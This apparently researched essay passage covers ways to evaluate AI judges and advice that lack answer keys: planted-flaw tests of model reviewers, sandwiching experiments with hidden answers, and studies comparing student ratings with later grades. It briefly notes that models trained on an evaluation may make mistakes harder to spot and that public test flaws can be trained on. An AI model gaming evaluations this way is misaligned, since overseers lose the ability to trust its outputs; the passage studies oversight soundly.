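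A judge can also miss a flaw when no polish has been added to the text. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) built 1,858 pairs of experiment proposals from published machine learning papers. One proposal in each pair contains a planted flaw, which typically changes about 2% of the text. Claude Opus 5 picked the sound proposal in both presentation orders for 77.9% of pairs, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Scoring proposals one at a time was harder. On 1,000 of the pairs, Opus 5 gave the sound version the higher score 68.8% of the time.

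In their reasoning, the models often noticed the flaw but excused it as standard practice. Sometimes they judged the flawed proposal more rigorous because it gave more detail. Two models did better on difficult pairs when Ebadian and colleagues told them that one design contained a flaw. So a judge may be able to find a flaw but not let it change the verdict, and a test should measure both whether the judge finds the flaw and whether the verdict takes it into account.

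### Mentioning a flaw and reacting to it

In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) tested whether automatic reviewers react to planted flaws. They edited 133 papers on AI to produce several versions of each. Some edits broke the argument, for example by turning a correlation into a cause, while others changed only things like spelling or layout. Automatic reviewers built on models that are now out of date then reviewed every version. The damaging edits had no significantly greater effect than the harmless ones on any reviewer's tone, score or attention to soundness. To check that their analysis could detect such an effect, the researchers wrote artificial reviews that mentioned each flaw and lowered the score, and the analysis did detect the difference.

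The harmless edits matter because a judge may react to any change. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) similarly combines edits that should reverse a verdict with paraphrases and layout changes that shouldn't affect it. *BabelJudge* (2026) includes an edit that repeats some of the answer's sentences at the end, which would also work on essays and advice. This makes the answer longer and strictly worse, so a judge that prefers the edited version is rewarding length.

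Results look better when evaluators count mentions of the planted errors, at least with newer models. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and counted how many each system pointed out. The best, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. But GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak didn't measure how many were mistaken. A reviewer can catch more planted errors just by complaining more, and an evaluator can correct for this by counting how often the same complaint appears in reviews of the original paper.

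Between them, the systems caught 93 errors. The seven they missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. This is worrying for advice, because the main fault in the first reply to the pharmacist is also an omission (it never mentions the company's funding).

Human reviewers miss planted errors too. In a test at the medical journal *BMJ*, reviewers read papers with nine major planted errors and found between 2.6 and 3 on average, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. The papers and errors differed too much from Litvak's to allow a comparison between people and AI.

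### What a planted-flaw test can miss

A good score shows only that the evaluation detects the kinds of flaw someone thought to plant. *FLAWS* (2025) makes the flaws more relevant by having a model list a paper's main claims and then introduce an error that undermines one of them. An evaluator of advice could similarly plant errors in the reasons behind a recommendation. Planted flaws may still be easier to find than natural ones. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), the mistaken steps in real students' mathematics were much less predictable to a language model than mistakes written by other models. Judges still badly misgraded 89% of the hard cases after the students' work was rewritten in a standard style.

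People also have to agree that the change makes the response worse. Ebadian and colleagues had people with graduate-level training check some of their pairs, and estimate from these checks that 86% of the planted flaws are real and consequential. In most of the rejected pairs, the checkers agreed that the edit had changed the method, but thought the new method was a legitimate alternative or a tradeoff, or that the severity of the flaw depended on unstated assumptions. Moral and personal questions would produce more of these disputes. For example, deleting a paragraph about the children's need for a secure income makes the pharmacist's advice worse only if one thinks the children's security should count.

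Running the test is cheap. Litvak paid about 30 cents per paper for GPT-5.5's reviews. Making good flaws and checking them is harder. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models caught nearly everything, and he never checked all 100 final errors by hand. The flaws also lose their value once they are public, since developers can train models on them.

### Hiding the answer from the rater

An evaluation can detect planted flaws and still favor the wrong answer to a new question. Researchers test for this by using questions with known answers, hiding those answers from the raters, and measuring how often the evaluation leads to the correct one. If the evaluation does well, they have some reason to use it on questions that nobody can answer.

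This is often called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between those of a non-expert and an expert. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a non-expert who supervises the model using the method under test, and an expert who can judge the result reliably but takes no part until the end. An answer key can replace the expert if the questions are factual, as in the debate experiments. If the task is open-ended, the test can be no more reliable than the expert's judgment.

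Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021, and Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried it in 2022. In their test, people who could talk to a chatbot answered difficult questions better than people or the chatbot did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the data and found that on factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Participants may have done well by answering what they already knew and trusting the chatbot on the rest, which wouldn't help them catch its mistakes.

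Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 192 people, using questions on medicine, two areas of law, and the grammar of the invented language Lojban. Each person answered four questions, three of which the chatbot had answered correctly. People knew that the chatbot was usually but not always right. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the chatbot, still below the chatbot's 75%. People who first read arguments for both answers were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, but not overall.

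The 71% combines two very different results. People rejected the chatbot's wrong answer in 72 of 192 cases, or 38%, which implies that they were right about 82% of the time when the chatbot was right. Their accuracy with another chatbot, if they behaved the same way, would be

0.82 × share it gets right + 0.38 × share it gets wrong

This gives 71% for a chatbot that is right three-quarters of the time and 60% for one that is right half the time. On open questions nobody knows how often the chatbot is right, so a single accuracy figure from a hidden-answer test can't be applied to them. Even the 38% slightly overstates how well the raters did, because in 20 of the 72 cases the chatbot supported the correct answer during the conversation.

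In a second experiment, people read a model's answer and could research it online. They became more confident in the answer even when it was wrong. The models in both experiments are long out of date, but a more persuasive model could make this problem worse.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, GPT-5-mini, and 1,886 questions from nine sources. On the main test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of people 49.9%. Choosing between their answers by confidence raised accuracy only to 69.3%. On the questions where the model was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. This gain came mostly from people accepting correct suggestions, and it wasn't significant when the model was wrong.

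### When the result may not carry over

A method can fail to transfer even between two tasks that both have answer keys. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that people were more accurate than the model at checking facts when the model was unsure, so combining the two was worthwhile. In the newer experiment, which used a broader set of questions, combining them added 0.4 points. That experiment also broke questions into parts, which improved people's accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not improve it on detecting deception.

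Questions without an answer key differ in other ways too. A fact can usually expose a wrong answer to a medical question, but the pharmacist's choice also depends on contested values. She has a stake in the answer, unlike someone paid to answer questions about Lojban. After developers train a model to score well on an evaluation, the model's mistakes may also become harder to spot than those in the original test, as happened in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

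An evaluator can check part of this in advance. She could choose a method using questions about medicine, then test it on questions that are closer to advice but still have answers, such as whether a contract clause is enforceable. She could also use people with a stake in the answer. If the method failed, that would be a good reason not to use it on career advice, though passing would leave the value judgments untested.

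Human experiments cost more than reviews by a model. Recchia and colleagues paid each participant £18.16, so their first experiment cost about £3,500 for 768 answers, not including the cost of writing questions that an expert could vouch for. These methods have been used mostly in experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using this kind of oversight in production.

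### Approval and later results in teaching

Finding out what happens to people after they take advice requires following them, which hidden-answer tests don't do. The best evidence comes from education, because universities routinely collect both students' ratings and their later grades.

The most famous case is a 1973 experiment by Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly, recounted in Knight's *The Dr. Fox Effect* (1977). The researchers expected that an impressive lecture could make experienced students feel they had learned something even if its content was irrelevant, conflicting and meaningless. To test this, they had an actor give such a lecture as "Dr. Fox", and they concluded that he had seduced his audience into believing they had learned something.

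The experiment is weaker than its fame suggests because it measured opinions, not learning, which makes it more like Forer's sketch than a study of outcomes. Later work also complicates its conclusion. Peer and Babad, in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, repeated the experiment with the original video and concluded that their results ruled out "educational seduction". In another experiment, whose abstract ncbi rofl reprinted in *Boys and girls, please open your textbooks to page 69*, 207 students watched one of six lectures that varied in content and seductiveness of delivery. Students who saw a seductive lecture did better on a 26-question test. An engaging manner can therefore improve learning as well as ratings, much as good formatting can make advice more useful.

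*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) used a much better measure of learning. The study followed 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in its compulsory courses. Everyone taking introductory calculus had the same syllabus and exams, and professors shared the grading, so a lenient professor couldn't raise her own students' grades. The students then had to take later courses that built on calculus, whether or not they had liked it.

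Professors whose students did well in the introductory course got better ratings from students, but on average their students did worse in later courses. Ratings were also negatively related to results in those later courses. The calculus professor who contributed least to later performance ranked sixth in ratings. Professors saw the exams in advance, so some may have prepared students for them in ways that left less lasting knowledge.

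Orzel, in *Faculty Evaluation Is Really Complicated*, points out that the negative correlation between a professor's effects on introductory and later results is small, so the finding doesn't mean that a university should hire the professors students dislike. The results also vary by subject. Across all the subjects they examined, Carrell and West describe ratings as "poor predictors" of later achievement, which is a weaker claim than that good ratings are a bad sign. The study also shows the risk of relying on an outcome measured too early. The introductory exam was an objective measure of learning, but professors who raised scores on it tended to lower their students' later results.

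### Feeling that one has learned

Approval and results can diverge within an hour. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) randomly divided 149 Harvard physics students into two groups. In one class, one group heard a polished lecture while the other tried to solve the same problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. The groups swapped methods in the next class. The handouts and solutions were identical. At the end of each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and then took a 12-question test.

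Students rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower after the active classes than after the lectures, but scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the tests. Because every student experienced both methods, differences between students can't explain the result. The researchers think students mistook the extra effort for a sign of poor learning. In interviews reported by The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, some students called the active classes "disjointed" and worried that nobody would correct their mistakes.

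The experiment covered only two class meetings per course, and a summary from Boise State University emphasizes that the students had little experience with fully student-centered classes. Their ratings might have improved with practice. The test also came right after class, so it doesn't show how much they remembered later.

Advice can also demand effort. To follow the second reply, the pharmacist has to find out how long the startup's money will last, while the first reply lets her stop thinking about the decision. If effort lowers her rating of the second reply, as it lowered the students' ratings, she will be marking down the more useful reply. Nobody has yet shown this for career advice.

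### Later results of AI help

Researchers have begun to measure what happens after people get help from AI, though few studies have an outcome measure as solid as later grades. Luettgau and colleagues checked people's well-being weeks after a chat, and Naveed and Fain had participants' emails graded. In both cases, approval or willingness to follow advice was a poor indicator of the benefit.

Regret is quicker to measure than later outcomes. In *Guidance Source Matters* (2025), people prepared and analyzed data with guidance credited to an AI, an expert or a group of analysts. Those with the AI guidance reported relying on it more (median 3, compared with 2 for the other two sources) and regretting that reliance more (median 5, compared with 2). A satisfaction rating taken before the task would not have shown this regret. But regret is also an opinion, and people may blame an AI more readily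 than an expert for the same mistake.

Memory can also distort regret, as when Forer's students forgot how highly they had rated his sketch. Someone who took a risky job and lost it may regret advice that was sensible given what anyone knew at the time. The evaluator should record ratings when people give them, and later collect facts about what happened as well as how people feel about it.

Nobody can know how their life would have gone with different advice, but random assignment lets an evaluator estimate the average effect. If chance decides which of two chatbots each person consults, the difference between the two groups' average later results estimates the effect of using one chatbot instead of the other. Without random assignment, people in easier situations may get more agreeable answers, and the evaluator can't tell whether they did well because of the advice or because of their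 situations.

The main cost is the number of people and the wait. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

16 / d²

people. An effect as large as the 0.46 in the physics experiment needs about 76 people per group if each person tries only one method. An effect of 0.1 needs 1,600, and if only half the people act on the advice, the average effect halves and the number rises to 6,400. By the time the startup succeeds or fails, the company that made the chatbot will probably have replaced it. Later outcomes are therefore more useful for learning which kinds of rating can be trusted than for choosing between this month's models.

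### Which questions each check can serve

The three checks suit different parts of the pharmacist's question.

| Why there is no answer key | Planted flaws | Hidden answers | Later outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste, such as a small office or a large hospital | Only damage that nearly everyone dislikes | No | No |
| A contested value, such as income or interesting work | False facts and broken reasoning | Only the factual parts | Can show the consequences, but not which matter most |
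| An answer that comes late or never, such as the startup's survival | Yes, if the flaw is clear today | Yes, using old cases | Yes, on average over many people |
| An answer this rater can't check, such as the contract clause | Yes | Yes | Only if events test it, for example in court |

An evaluator can also use old cases and hide the outcome instead of an answer. She could show raters advice given to people who joined startups five years ago, without saying which companies survived. She would need to ensure that neither the raters nor a model judge recognized the companies. She would also need many cases, because a good decision can end badly.

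No outcome can settle a matter of taste. If the pharmacist enjoys the small office in March and dislikes it by October, her taste may have changed, or she may have learned something about the office.
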